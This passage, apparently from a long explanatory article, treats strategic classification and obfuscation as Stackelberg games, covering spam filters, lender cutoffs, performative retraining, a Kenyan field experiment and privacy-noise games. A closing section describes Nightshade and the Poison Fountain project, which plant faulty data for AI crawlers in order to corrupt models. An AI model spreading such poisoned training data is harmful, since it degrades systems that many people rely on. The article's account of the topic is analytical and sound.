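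FRAT improved on the single network by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100, but each training step on CIFAR-10 took more than four times as long. The comparison also sets four networks against one, so some of the gain may come from the extra capacity and not from randomising. The accuracies are upper bounds, because they measure how each mixture performs against only two attacks. Exploitability depends on the best possible attack, which nobody can compute for networks of this size.

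## What changes when one side commits first?

In the attack-or-defend game, the operator defended with probability 0.75 and had a payoff of −2.5. Suppose the operator instead commits to a defence rate and announces it before the manipulator chooses. If that rate is just above 0.75, an attack has a negative expected payoff, so the manipulator stays away. The operator's only loss then comes from running the defence, and its payoff rises to about −1.5. Without the commitment, the operator would switch the defence off once the attacks stopped.

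If the follower always has a single best response, a leader never does worse than at a Nash equilibrium, because it can commit to its equilibrium strategy. Ties complicate this. At a defence rate of exactly 0.75, attacking and staying away are equally good for the manipulator, but the operator's payoff is −5.5 if the manipulator attacks and −1.5 if it stays away. A cautious leader therefore assumes that the follower will break ties in the way that harms the leader most.

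### A problem on two levels

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, apply this reasoning to a spam filter whose operator commits to a model that senders can then study. If $w$ stands for the filter's weights, $X$ for the messages after alteration, $L$ for the learner's loss and $M$ for the sender's, the learner solves

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{X\in S(w)}L(w,X),\qquad S(w)=\arg\min_{X'}M(w,X').$$

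The set $S(w)$ contains the sender's best responses to the weights $w$. Taking the maximum over this set is cautious, because it assumes that the sender breaks ties in the way that is worst for the classifier. This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation is nested inside another. Such problems are NP-hard even when every loss and constraint is linear, so no known method solves all large cases quickly.

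Brückner and Scheffer found a tractable special case. They let the sender move a message anywhere in feature space, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance, and give the sender a smooth, convex loss. The sender's best response is then to shift each message's features along $w$, the direction in which the score changes fastest. If the sender's loss is the score itself and $\rho$ is the weight on the penalty, every score falls by $\lVert w\rVert^2/\rho$. The learner can substitute this formula into its training problem, which leaves only one optimisation to solve.

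The formula also shows why larger weights don't protect the filter from manipulation. Suppose $\rho$ is 10 and the squared length of $w$ is 5, so each score falls by 0.5. Doubling every weight doubles the gap between the scores of spam and legitimate mail, but it makes each score fall by 2, four times as much.

Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on four collections of real email, the largest with 169,612 messages. They trained each filter on 400 of the oldest messages and tested it on later ones in chronological order. The best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than a support vector machine, a standard classifier, in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. Against a filter designed for simultaneous play, it did better in 16 comparisons and worse in 14. These results support modelling the sender, but they give little reason to prefer commitment to simultaneous play.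 The senders wrote their messages without seeing any of these filters, so the test measured how well the filters handled ordinary changes in spam over time. Most of the filters performed similarly on a collection that covered only about three months.

### Why the classifier shifts its cutoff

*Strategic classification* usually means the version of this game in which people alter their own data to get a better decision. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) introduce it in *Strategic Classification* with the example of a school noticing that pupils do better if their parents own many books. If the school used the number of books to decide admissions, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

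In this model, the classifier's operator publishes a rule, and each person then decides whether to change their features. Acceptance is worth 1 to the person and rejection −1, so a person who would otherwise be rejected will change their features to be accepted if the disutility of doing so is less than 2. The operator wants its decisions to match what people deserved before they changed their features.

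Suppose a lender's applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those above 60 would repay a loan. Raising a score costs an applicant 0.2 per point and does not make them more likely to repay. If a loan is worth 2 to each applicant, they will raise their scores by up to 10 points to get accepted.

| Published cutoff | Original scores of those accepted | Wrong decisions | Original scores of those who pay to move |
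|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Above 50 | 10% | 50 to 60 |
| 65 | Above 55 | 5% | 55 to 65 |
| 70 | Above 60 | None | 60 to 70 |
| 75 | Above 65 | 5% | 65 to 75 |

The lender does best by publishing a cutoff of 70, which is 10 points above the true cutoff. Everyone who would repay can reach it, and nobody else finds it worthwhile to raise their score that far.

Raising the cutoff from 60 to 70 gives the lender perfect accuracy, but it shifts the cost of manipulation to different applicants without reducing it. At either cutoff, a tenth of the applicants manipulate their scores, at an average cost of 1 each. At 60, they are people who would not repay and who get loans by manipulating. At 70, they are people who would repay but must manipulate to be accepted, although the lender would accept them at their true scores if nobody could manipulate. Applicants whose true scores are above 70 bear no cost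 at either cutoff.

A single shift in the cutoff no longer works if applicants have different costs for raising their scores. Suppose half of them can raise their scores by up to 20 points and the other half by only 5. A cutoff of 65 wrongly accepts people in the first group with original scores between 45 and 60, while a cutoff of 80 wrongly rejects people in the second group with original scores between 60 and 75. At every cutoff from 65 to 80, 7.5 per cent of all decisions are wrong, so moving the cutoff within this range only changes how the errors are divided between the groups.

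Real classifiers use many features, but Hardt and colleagues show that the problem often still reduces to choosing one cutoff. In the simplest case, they assume that each possible set of features $x$ has a score $g(x)$, and that moving from $x$ to $y$ reduces a person's payoff by $g(y)-g(x)$, or by nothing if $y$ has a lower score. Anyone who wants to be accepted will then move to the lowest-scoring set of features that the classifier accepts. The operator loses nothing by also accepting every set that scores at least as high, so the best classifier accepts everything above some score $t$. To find $t$, the operator tries each candidate on its training data and counts the errors that would result if everyone with a score above $t-2$ were accepted.

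A feature that people can change at no cost doesn't affect the total cost, so this classifier ignores it even if it predicts well in data nobody has manipulated. The method is fast because it searches for a single number. For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, including when the operator already knows every person's correct label.

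### How update speed decides who leads

The lender in this example publishes a rule and leaves it in place long enough for everyone to respond. Many online platforms instead retrain faster than their users can adapt. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, show that retraining this quickly can reverse the order of play.

When one side updates less often than the other, time can be divided into epochs in which the slower side updates once and the faster side then updates many times. Given enough updates, the faster side gets close to its best response before the slower side moves again. The slower side is therefore in the position of a Stackelberg leader, because the results of its choice depend on how the other side responds. For example, if a filter retrains every few hours and a spammer revises messages once a week, the spammer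 gains little by beating today's filter. The week's earnings depend on the filter retrained on the new messages, so the spammer does best to choose messages with the retraining in mind.

An operator that updates slowly can approach the equilibrium in which it leads, even if it doesn't know the manipulators' costs. It deploys a slightly altered model, waits for people to adapt, measures the loss and moves towards alterations that reduced it. Zrnic and colleagues prove that with $d$ weights and $T$ epochs, the operator's total excess loss grows no faster than $\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$, so the bound on the average excess loss halves each time $T$ grows sixteenfold. The proof requires that the operator's loss after people respond is a convex function of its weights, and that people come close to their best response within each epoch.

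An operator who updates quickly can use ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on current data. Play then approaches the equilibrium in which the manipulators lead, if their average regret falls to zero.

Zrnic and colleagues found that both sides sometimes prefer the manipulators to commit first. A linear regression with one feature shows why. Suppose the true outcome is the feature's original value plus random noise, and the model predicts it by multiplying the reported value by a weight. The original values have mean 0 and variance 1. Manipulators want high predictions and can raise every reported value by the same amount, up to 2.

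| Who leads | Manipulators raise the feature by | Model's weight | Model's loss beyond the noise | Manipulators' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Manipulators | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When the model commits first, its weight is fixed before the manipulators choose, so they raise the feature as far as they can. The model's best choice is therefore to give the feature little weight. When the manipulators commit first, the model's weight depends on how far they raise the feature. If they raise it by $m$, the model responds with a weight of $1/(1+m^2)$, so they gain $m/(1+m^2)$, which is largest at $m=1$. Stopping there leaves the feature more informative, which benefits both sides.

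This example relies on the model having no constant term. With one, the model could subtract the uniform shift, and the order of play would make no difference. The logistic regression model in Zrnic and colleagues' classification example also has no constant, but adding one could not simply undo the manipulation, because only people with negative labels alter their features. Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides in this example do at least as well when the manipulators lead, whatever the original data look like.

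In simulations with a manipulation limit of 2, both sides did strictly better if the manipulators led when 10 or 50 per cent of people had positive labels. When 90 per cent did, or when the limit was reduced to 1, the two equilibria were the same. The advantage appeared when many people were manipulating and each could move far.

The argument also treats the manipulators as a single player. One spammer among thousands has little reason to hold back, because doing so barely affects the next filter. Zrnic and colleagues describe a real case in which the leaders acted together. Ride-hailing drivers switched off their apps at the same time, waited for the platform's algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and came back online.

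Updating quickly also takes computing time and newly manipulated examples. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of each retraining requires, using real spam data and simulated manipulation. Both amounts rose rapidly as manipulation became more frequent. The paper's alternative uses a network trained in advance on many different tables of data, which can classify new items by reading labelled examples without changing its weights. Adding simulated manipulated items to those examples kept both amounts much lower, but the simulation still needs a model of how people respond to the classifier.

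### Retraining until nothing changes

Many operators simply retrain on the latest data without modelling anyone's response. The general theory of models that change the data they later receive is called performative prediction, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as a special case. Let $D(w)$ be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with weights $w$, and let $\ell$ be the loss. A model $w_S$ is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that it itself produces:

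$$w_S=\arg\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(w_S)}\,\ell(w,z).$$

An operator who retrains at this point gets the same model back. The Stackelberg optimum $w^*$ is different, because the operator takes into account that each candidate model would produce different data:

$$w^*=\arg\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(w)}\,\ell(w,z).$$

Suppose a lender wants to estimate an applicant's quality $q$, which has mean 0 and variance 1. It sees a reported figure $x$ and predicts quality as $wx$. Applicants differ in their ability to manipulate the figure, $a$, which has mean 0 and standard deviation $s$ and is unrelated to quality. The more weight the lender gives the figure, the more they manipulate it, so $x=q+wa$. If the lender deploys the weight $w$ and then fits a new weight $w'$ to the resulting data, its expected squared error on those data is

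$$(1-w')^2+s^2w^2w'^2,$$

and the best new weight is $w'=1/(1+s^2w^2)$.

With $s=1$ and a starting weight of 1, retraining produces weights of 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually settles at the stable point of 0.68, where the error is 0.318. A lender who accounts for the response from the start chooses a weight of 0.59 and has an error of 0.289. Retraining therefore converges to a model that is optimal for the data that results from deploying it, but has a higher error than another model the lender could have deployed.

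Retraining may also fail to converge. With $s=2.5$, the lender's weight on the figure ends up alternating between 0.8 and 0.2. The high weight provokes so much manipulation that the lender nearly stops using the figure. The manipulation then subsides, the figure looks reliable again, and the lender raises the weight. The same kind of cycle appeared in Dalvi and colleagues' word-adding experiment.

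A standard condition for convergence compares two quantities. The first, $\alpha$, measures how sharply the loss curves around the best model when the data are held fixed. The second, $\varepsilon$, measures how much the slope of the loss changes when a change in the deployed model alters the data. Successive steps of retraining then satisfy

$$\lVert w_{t+1}-w_t\rVert\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\,\lVert w_t-w_{t-1}\rVert.$$

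If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\alpha$, retraining is a contraction, meaning that each step is shorter than the last by at least a fixed proportion, so the weights converge. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the lender, with weights between 0 and 1, it guarantees convergence only if $s$ is below about 0.71, but retraining converges for any $s$ up to 2.

Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, extend the condition to several players whose models jointly affect the data, such as competing firms that forecast demand and set prices. In each round, the players move to the Nash equilibrium for the current data. Their choices then change the data, and the process repeats until the equilibrium stays the same. With $n$ players, it converges if

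$$\alpha>\sqrt{\varepsilon_1^2+\cdots+\varepsilon_n^2}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 2 and every $\varepsilon_i$ is 1, the condition holds for three players, since √3 is about 1.73, but not for five. Earlier results relied on constants that nobody can calculate without knowing how the data respond. Zhong and colleagues estimate each $\varepsilon_i$ from changes in the slope of the loss during retraining and adjust the players' losses until the condition holds. The estimate covers only the models tried so far, so it could miss a stronger response to an untried model.

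### Why a predictor should underuse manipulable data

The gap between the lender's weights of 0.68 and 0.59 illustrates a general result. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) proves that, under its model's assumptions, a designer who can commit should make decisions less sensitive to manipulable data than they are at the stable point.

At the stable point, the weight is the best one for the current data, so lowering it very slightly has almost no direct effect on accuracy. It also makes manipulation less worthwhile, so the data become more informative. The benefit from better data outweighs the direct loss at first, so the designer should keep lowering the weight until the two effects balance. For the lender, this happens at a weight of 0.59.

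The weight of 0.59 looks wrong once applicants have responded to it, because the best weight for the data they produced is 0.74. An analyst who looked only at those data would conclude that the lender was wasting information. But if the lender raised the weight to 0.74 and applicants came to expect it, they would manipulate more, and continued retraining would bring the weight back to 0.68.

Therefore, only someone who can resist using information they already have can get this gain. A law or published formula that is difficult to change may help. Competition makes it harder, because a bank that underuses credit data gives an advantage to rivals that use it fully, while all the banks benefit from the better data.

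### A field experiment in Kenya

Whether such corrections help in practice depends on how real people respond to a rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested this with 1,557 people in Kenya. Their smartphone app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them based on the data. It imitated digital lending apps, which use similar records to decide how much credit to offer.

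Their method predicts an outcome $y_i$, such as income, from a list of behaviours $x_i$, such as the number of calls a person makes. The prediction is a weighted sum with weights $\beta$. People gain from a higher prediction but pay a cost that grows with the square of each change in behaviour. If a matrix $C_i$ describes person $i$'s costs, a suitable choice of units makes the best response a change of $C_i^{-1}\beta$. The method therefore chooses the weights that minimise

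$$\sum_i\Bigl(y_i-\beta^{\top}\bigl(x_i+C_i^{-1}\beta\bigr)\Bigr)^2.$$

Ordinary least squares leaves out the term $C_i^{-1}\beta$, so it fits the weights to behaviour that will change once people know the rule. Including the term tends to make the method rely less on behaviours that are easy to change.

To estimate the costs, the researchers offered participants randomly assigned payments to change particular behaviours, such as making more calls or receiving fewer texts in a given week. Participants found outgoing communication easier to change than incoming, and texts easier to change than calls. Simple measures, such as the average length of a call, were easier to manipulate than complex ones, such as how much call length varied.

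The researchers then offered people rewards for using their phones like a particular type of person. One message promised up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that the recipient had a high income. They also varied how much participants knew about the rule behind the guess. When the rule was transparent, performance fell by an average of 23 per cent with standard methods and by about 8 per cent with the method that accounted for manipulation.

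This is stronger evidence than a simulation because people with money at stake chose their own responses. But the researchers had measured manipulation costs in the same experiment, and participants had limited time and a modest reward. A lender would have to estimate these costs for borrowers who might have months to learn the rule and much more to gain.

Björkegren and colleagues also found in simulations that manipulation can make predictions more accurate. This happens when the people the operator wants to select can change a behaviour more easily than others can, so the change reveals something about them. The operator may then want to keep a feature that people can manipulate.

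### When the leader misjudges the follower

The lender with the cutoff of 70 assumed that applicants could climb by up to 10 points. If they can climb only 5, it wrongly rejects those with original scores between 60 and 65. If they can climb 15, it wrongly accepts those between 55 and 60. In general, if the lender raises the cutoff by $d$ points and applicants can climb $r$, the share of wrong decisions is $|r-d|$ per cent, compared with $r$ per cent if it leaves the cutoff at 60. Raising the cutoff therefore reduces errors as long as $d$ is less than $2r$. A lender that expects applicants to climb more than twice as far as they can makes more errors than one that ignores manipulation, and all its errors are rejections of qualified people.

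Hardt and colleagues tested a similar mistake on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They set rough costs for changing a review by hand, with a high cost for removing a link, since that would defeat the purpose of the spam, and a low cost for adding words. They then gave the classifier a distorted version of these costs, while simulated spammers responded to the undistorted costs plus a further cost missing from the classifier's version. The classifier still outperformed a support vector machine, even when there was only a small amount of manipulation. However, the simulated spammers were built from nearly the same assumptions as the classifier.

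When an operator keeps its rule secret, people must guess it, a game called *strategic classification in the dark*. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that the operator can also go wrong by assuming that people respond to the real rule. Suppose the lender sets the cutoff at 70 but keeps it secret, and applicants believe it is 60. Those with scores between 60 and 70 see no reason to improve their scores, so the lender rejects them all. A tenth of its decisions are wrong, and publishing the cutoff would have prevented these errors.

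An operator can also overestimate what manipulators are willing to do, for example by expecting them to send gibberish. In their 2025 bilevel model, Benfield and colleagues add a limit to the follower's problem that keeps altered messages similar to the originals. In their experiments, this model performed better on average than an unrestricted version. The right limit depends on the manipulator. An operator could estimate it by comparing original and altered messages, but operators rarely have the originals, so Benfield and colleagues suggest trying several limits and keeping the one that works best.

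When the operator cannot measure costs in advance, it can try to learn from how people respond. Ordinary regret is misleading here because it assumes people would have submitted the same data under any classifier. If the lender publishes a cutoff of 60, applicants with original scores between 50 and 60 all move to exactly 60. A cutoff of 60.1 then appears to reject them all, but nearly all of them would have moved to 60.1 if the lender had published it. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) uses Stackelberg regret, which compares the operator's loss with the loss of the best fixed classifier, given how people would have responded to that classifier. By this measure, 60.1 is hardly an improvement, and the lender should have published 70.

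The same problem arises when a data collector pays outside computers for calculations and does not know which of them are dishonest. Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise*, describe models in which the collector commits to accepting results only if they agree to within a published tolerance. Dishonest participants want to distort the result but earn nothing if the collector rejects it. Early versions assumed that the collector knew how these participants weighed distorting the result against having it accepted. In later versions, the collector learns by trying different tolerances over repeated rounds, and one version also counts the collector's losses while it learns.

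## What happens when many people obfuscate their own data?

People who obfuscate their own data often do not gain from the classifier's mistakes, unlike most of the manipulators discussed so far. A driver who blurs the location that a traffic app collects still wants accurate forecasts, which depend on data from all the other drivers. If every driver blurs their location, each gains some privacy but all get worse forecasts.

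In the 2016 game by Pawlick and Zhu, the level of protection that the learner announces is the amount of random noise it will add to everyone's data. Each of the $n$ users then decides how much more to add to their own. The noise comes from bell curves with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_L$ for the learner and $\sigma_i$ for user $i$. Because the noises are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add, so the total noise in user $i$'s data has standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma_L^2+\sigma_i^2}$. For example, if the learner's noise has standard deviation 3 and a user's has 4, the total has 5.

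The users want to hide their data from the learner, so adding noise after the learner has read the data would not protect them. The learner has to add the noise inside sealed hardware that it cannot look into, or collect the data at a coarser resolution.

### How the model measures privacy and accuracy

For privacy, the model relies on differential privacy, a framework that Cynthia Dwork proposed. It limits how much any one record can affect what an observer sees. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two databases that differ in a single record. A procedure $\mathcal A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $c$ of possible outputs,

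$$P(\mathcal A(D)\in c)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\mathcal A(D')\in c)+\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, no noisy record is more than about 1.11 times as likely given one true record as given another, so the learner can infer little about a user's true record from the noisy one.

If each record is a list of numbers whose length as a vector is at most 1, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives

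$$\varepsilon=\frac{2\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

as long as the result is below 1. For $\delta$ = 1/100,000, a standard deviation of 20 gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.48. That is noise twenty times as large as the record itself. A single record is then almost useless to the learner, which has to rely on the noise averaging out over many users.

For accuracy, the model assumes that the learner trains by empirical risk minimisation, the usual search for the weights $f$ with the lowest average loss, here with an added penalty on large weights whose strength is $\Lambda$:

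$$f_d=\arg\min_f\;\frac{\Lambda}{2}\lVert f\rVert^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\tilde x_i,y_i;f).$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is user $i$'s record after both sides have added noise and $y_i$ is its label. The loss of accuracy is how much worse $f_d$ does on fresh, unaltered data than the best possible weights. Pawlick and Zhu take it to be proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n\Lambda^2}\Bigl(\sigma_L^2+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\sigma_j^2\Bigr).$$

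Writing $E$ for this expression, user $i$'s payoff is

$$U_i=G_i-\gamma_i E-\frac{P_i}{1+\rho_i\sqrt{\sigma_L^2+\sigma_i^2}}-C_i\,\mathbf 1[\sigma_i>0].$$

$G_i$ is what the classifier would be worth to the user if nobody added noise, and $\gamma_i$ sets how much the user minds losing accuracy. $P_i$ is the privacy loss when there is no noise, and $\rho_i$ sets how fast noise reduces it. The last term is a flat cost $C_i$, which the user incurs by adding any amount of noise. Browser extensions such as TrackMeNot are free, but finding one and learning to use it takes the same time however much noise it adds.

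The learner's payoff has the same four parts:

$$U_L=G_L-\gamma_L E-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{P_i}{1+\rho_i\sqrt{\sigma_L^2+\sigma_i^2}}-C_L\,\mathbf 1[\sigma_L>0].$$

The third term is the users' average privacy loss. Pawlick and Zhu include it because they assume that a learner benefits from protecting its users, for example by attracting their business.

### Why users add more noise than suits them

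A user's own noise reduces that user's privacy loss in full, whatever the number of users. In the other middle term, the accuracy loss, $\sigma_i^2$ has a weight of only $\gamma_i/(n^2\Lambda^2)$, because the formula averages the noise over $n$ users and the effect of that average also shrinks as the training set grows. But every user suffers this accuracy loss, so together they lose $n$ times as much as the person who added the noise takes into account.

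Suppose there are 25 identical users with $P=40$, $\rho=1$ and $\gamma/\Lambda^2=125$, and leave the flat cost aside for now. One user's variance then costs that user 0.2 per unit and costs all 25 users together 5 per unit. If $a$ is the cost that a decision-maker takes into account, the best amount of noise satisfies

$$2a\sigma(1+\sigma)^2=P.$$

A user who counts only their own loss has $a=0.2$ and chooses a standard deviation of 4. If the users could agree on a common level, $a$ would be 5 and they would choose a standard deviation of 1.

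| Noise added by every user | Accuracy loss per user | Privacy loss per user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1, the best common level | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 4, what each chooses alone | 80 | 8 | 88 |

When users act independently, they end up worse off than if nobody had obfuscated. Yet no user benefits from being the only one to stop, because someone who stops adding noise gains 3.2 in accuracy but loses 32 in privacy.

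Pawlick and Zhu compare obfuscation by many users to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each prisoner does best to betray the other although both would be better off if neither did. In their model, the classifier's accuracy is a public good, which each user's noise slightly reduces. Because the noise terms add up, a user's best choice does not depend on what the others do. The learner can therefore treat all the users as a single follower.

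### How the learner can persuade users to stop

The flat cost lets the learner stop users from adding noise by adding enough itself. In the example, users want a total noise level of 4 and do not care who adds it. If the learner adds a little, they top it up to 4, and the learner gains nothing. As the learner adds more, topping up brings users less extra privacy, and they all stop at once when that extra privacy is no longer worth the flat cost.

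With a flat cost of 9, this happens when the learner adds noise at level 1. A user who adds no noise has a privacy loss of 20. A user who raises the total noise to 4 also loses 20, made up of a privacy loss of 8, an extra accuracy loss of 3 and the flat cost of 9. If the learner adds slightly more than 1, users go from adding noise at a level of about 3.9 to adding none. The accuracy loss falls from 80 to about 5, and each user's total loss falls from 97, including the flat cost, to about 25.

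The lower the cost of obfuscation, the more noise the learner must add. With a flat cost of 3, it needs a noise level of about 2 and has an accuracy loss of almost 20. If obfuscation cost nothing, the learner would have to add the full noise level of 4 itself and would lose as much accuracy as before.

Pawlick and Zhu found the same pattern numerically, because the sudden jump makes the users' best response awkward to write as a formula. They compared flat costs of 10, 20 and 30, with everything else unchanged. At 10, the noise needed to stop users from obfuscating would have lowered the learner's payoff overall, so the learner did better adding none. At 20 and 30, the learner did better by adding enough noise to protect users. These costs are in simulated payoff units, not measured time or money. In an earlier version of the paper, users who cared more about privacy also required more noise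 before they stopped obfuscating.

The model's payoffs use $E$ as the accuracy loss, but Pawlick and Zhu prove only that the loss is *at most* of the order of $E$. The two must differ when the noise is heavy, because $E$ grows without limit while the penalty on large weights keeps the classifier's loss on clean data bounded, however noisy its training data are. The total of 88 in the example could therefore overstate the harm that users do to each other. The 1/n² weight is part of the same bound, so the model gives a reason to expect too much obfuscation but no reliable estimate of how much.

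### Three equilibria in a large crowd

In the 2016 game, users harm each other but don't influence each other's choices. In *A Mean-Field Stackelberg Game Approach for Obfuscation Adoption in Empirical Risk Minimization* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017), users' choices also affect each other, so obfuscation can spread. The term "mean-field" comes from physics, where it is often easier to calculate how a particle responds to the average effect of all the others than to follow every pair. Similarly, each user in the game responds only to the average noise of everyone else. The users are in equilibrium when their responses produce the same average noise that they are responding to.

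The new payoff for a user is

$$U_i=A\,e^{-\varepsilon_g}-P\,(1-e^{-\varepsilon_p})-C\,\mathbf 1[\sigma_i>0].$$

$A$ is the benefit of a fully accurate classifier, $P$ is the harm from losing all privacy, and $C$ is the fixed penalty for obfuscating. The accuracy loss $\varepsilon_g$ is $\kappa=1/(\Lambda^2 n)$ times the learner's variance plus the users' average variance, and $\varepsilon_p$ is inversely proportional to the total noise on the user's own record. Because of the exponential, the benefit from accuracy shrinks towards zero as noise increases but never becomes negative, so once other people's noise has ruined the classifier, a user who adds more loses almost no further benefit.

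Suppose $A=10$, $P=8$ and $C=1$, the learner adds no noise, and each user adds either none or a very large maximum amount. If nobody else obfuscates, a user gets 10 − 8 = 2 by adding nothing. Adding the maximum destroys the classifier and leaves the user with −1. If everybody else obfuscates, the classifier is already useless, so adding nothing gives −8 and adding the maximum gives −1. Everyone adding nothing and everyone adding the maximum are therefore both equilibria, and users could cascade from one to the other. Pawlick and Zhu assume that users settle on the equilibrium without noise because it is better for all of them.

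The learner then chooses its promise, taking this behaviour into account. $A_L$ is the value of accuracy to the learner, and $C_L$ is its flat cost of adding noise.

| Equilibrium | Users' noise | Learner's noise | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | None | None | $P-C<A$ |
| Full obfuscation | Maximum | None | $P-C>A$ and $\kappa>\ln\frac{A_L}{C_L}\,\ln\frac{P}{P-C}$ |
| Promised protection | None | Just enough to satisfy users | $P-C>A$ and $\kappa<\ln\frac{A_L}{C_L}\,\ln\frac{P}{P-C}$ |

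In the status quo, users would rather give up all their privacy than lose the classifier, so the learner has no reason to protect them. Under full obfuscation, protecting users would reduce accuracy more than the learner can tolerate, and the classifier is worthless to everyone. Under promised protection, the learner adds noise because users would obfuscate their data if it didn't, so none of them do.

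The product of logarithms comes from comparing the learner's options. Promising noise with the variance $\tau^2$ that satisfies users gives the learner $A_Le^{-\kappa\tau^2}-C_L$, which is positive when $\kappa\tau^2<\ln(A_L/C_L)$. A learner who values accuracy more is therefore more willing to add noise, because it has more to lose if users obfuscate. Pawlick and Zhu approximate $\tau^2$ by $1/\ln(P/(P-C))$, but their own formula for $\varepsilon_p$ implies that this logarithm should be squared, which raises the noise required when $C$ is small relative to $P$.

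Pawlick and Zhu expect that obfuscation will become easier and people more aware of privacy, which would end the status quo. But their conditions suggest that this could easily lead to full obfuscation. As the cost $C$ approaches zero, so does $\ln(P/(P-C))$, and satisfying users is no longer worthwhile for the learner. The threat of obfuscation works best when $C$ is above zero but not too high.

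The status quo may also be less stable than the table implies. Users choose between no noise and the maximum only because one user adding the maximum is enough to ruin the classifier. In a large crowd, a moderate amount of noise can hide one person's data with hardly any effect on accuracy. This happens, for example, with the same values of $A$, $P$ and $C$, 1,000 users, $\Lambda=1$ and the constants of proportionality set to 1. If nobody else obfuscates, a user who adds noise with a standard deviation of 74 gets about 8.8, compared with 2 for adding none. If all 1,000 add that much, the benefit from accuracy falls from 10 to about 0.04, and each user then gains by adding more. They end up close to −1 each, although $P-C$ is less than $A$ and so, according to the table, nobody would obfuscate.

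Protection promised by the learner does not have this problem. If the learner adds enough noise that a user's remaining privacy loss is no greater than the cost $C$ of obfuscating, no amount of obfuscation is worth that cost.

### When the user commits first

The order of play reverses if the user's software is fixed and the learner can study it. Shokri, Theodorakopoulos and colleagues (2012), in *Protecting Location Privacy*, consider someone whose phone reports a false location $r'$ in place of the true location $r$ with probability $f(r'\mid r)$. The learner knows these probabilities and how often the user visits each place, $\psi(r)$, and makes the best guess $\hat r$ it can. The user's privacy is the learner's expected error. If $d(\hat r,r)$ is the distance between the guess and the truth, the user chooses $f$ to maximise

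$$\sum_{r'}\min_{\hat r}\sum_r \psi(r)\,f(r'\mid r)\,d(\hat r,r).$$

The user also limits how much the false locations may degrade the service. The game is zero-sum, and linear programming solves it for both sides.

Suppose someone uses an app at home 70 per cent of the time and at a clinic 30 per cent of the time, and privacy is the probability that the learner guesses the location wrong. If the phone always reports "home", the learner guesses "home", and both the learner and the app have the wrong location 30 per cent of the time. If the phone instead reports either place at random with equal probability, privacy is the same, but the app has the wrong location half the time. No method can raise privacy above 30 per cent, because the learner can always ignore the report and guess "home".

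Shokri and colleagues tested their method on a month of location records from 11 people in Lausanne. Each person's privacy reached a level beyond which accepting worse service did not increase it. Against the best attack, the optimal method gave more privacy than the common practice of reporting a random nearby location, especially if the user would tolerate only a small loss of service. The nearby-location method could appear to do better than the optimal one only when the researchers tested it against a weaker attack.

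This model has no collective-action problem, because one person's false locations affect only that person's service. *Location Privacy Protection Game against Adversary through Multi-user Cooperative Obfuscation* (2023) later models people who share the answers to their queries, but it also assumes no conflict between users, and they still move before the learner. The dilemma in Pawlick and Zhu's games arises because users rely on a classifier trained on each other's data.

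### Glaze, Nightshade and Poison Fountain

The best-known tools for altering one's own data today are for artists. Glaze and Nightshade, both from a group at the University of Chicago, make small changes to an image before the artist posts it online. Glaze makes it harder for an image generator to learn the artist's style. Nightshade can cause a generator that trains on the altered images to confuse one kind of object with another. Nightshade's developers describe it as a tool for artists to use as a group, and say they want to make training on unlicensed images expensive enough that companies pay for licences. This reasoning is similar to that behind promised protection, with payment or consent in place of noise.

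Glaze's developers report millions of downloads, but it is unclear from this how many altered images end up in training data. The protection also may not last. In 2025, a team including researchers from Cambridge and Darmstadt presented a method to detect and remove such changes. An artist cannot update an image that someone has already copied, so the learner has the advantage of moving last, as in Shokri and colleagues' game.

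Poison Fountain, a project that started in January 2026, has a more hostile aim. It asks website owners to link to pages of faulty data so that crawlers, the programs that gather text for AI companies, will collect them. Its members want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to a statement on its website reported by Futurism. Such a participant gains when the learner loses accuracy. In Pawlick and Zhu's terms, $\gamma_i$ is negative, and a promise of privacy would not change the participant's behaviour. TechRadar's *The poison AI movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* objects that adding false information makes AI systems less reliable for everyone, which is the shared loss in the 2016 game.

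There is little evidence of how widely people have adopted the project. An unaffiliated developer has written a plug-in, *Discourse Poison Fountain*, for a popular type of online forum. By default, it adds the faulty pages to the site's list of pages that crawlers should skip, so a crawler that respects the list never collects them. The plug-in therefore works as a conditional threat, which a company can avoid by following the site's rules. Futurism notes that it is not yet clear whether AI companies can easily filter out the faulty data.

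### How much damage can a few people do?

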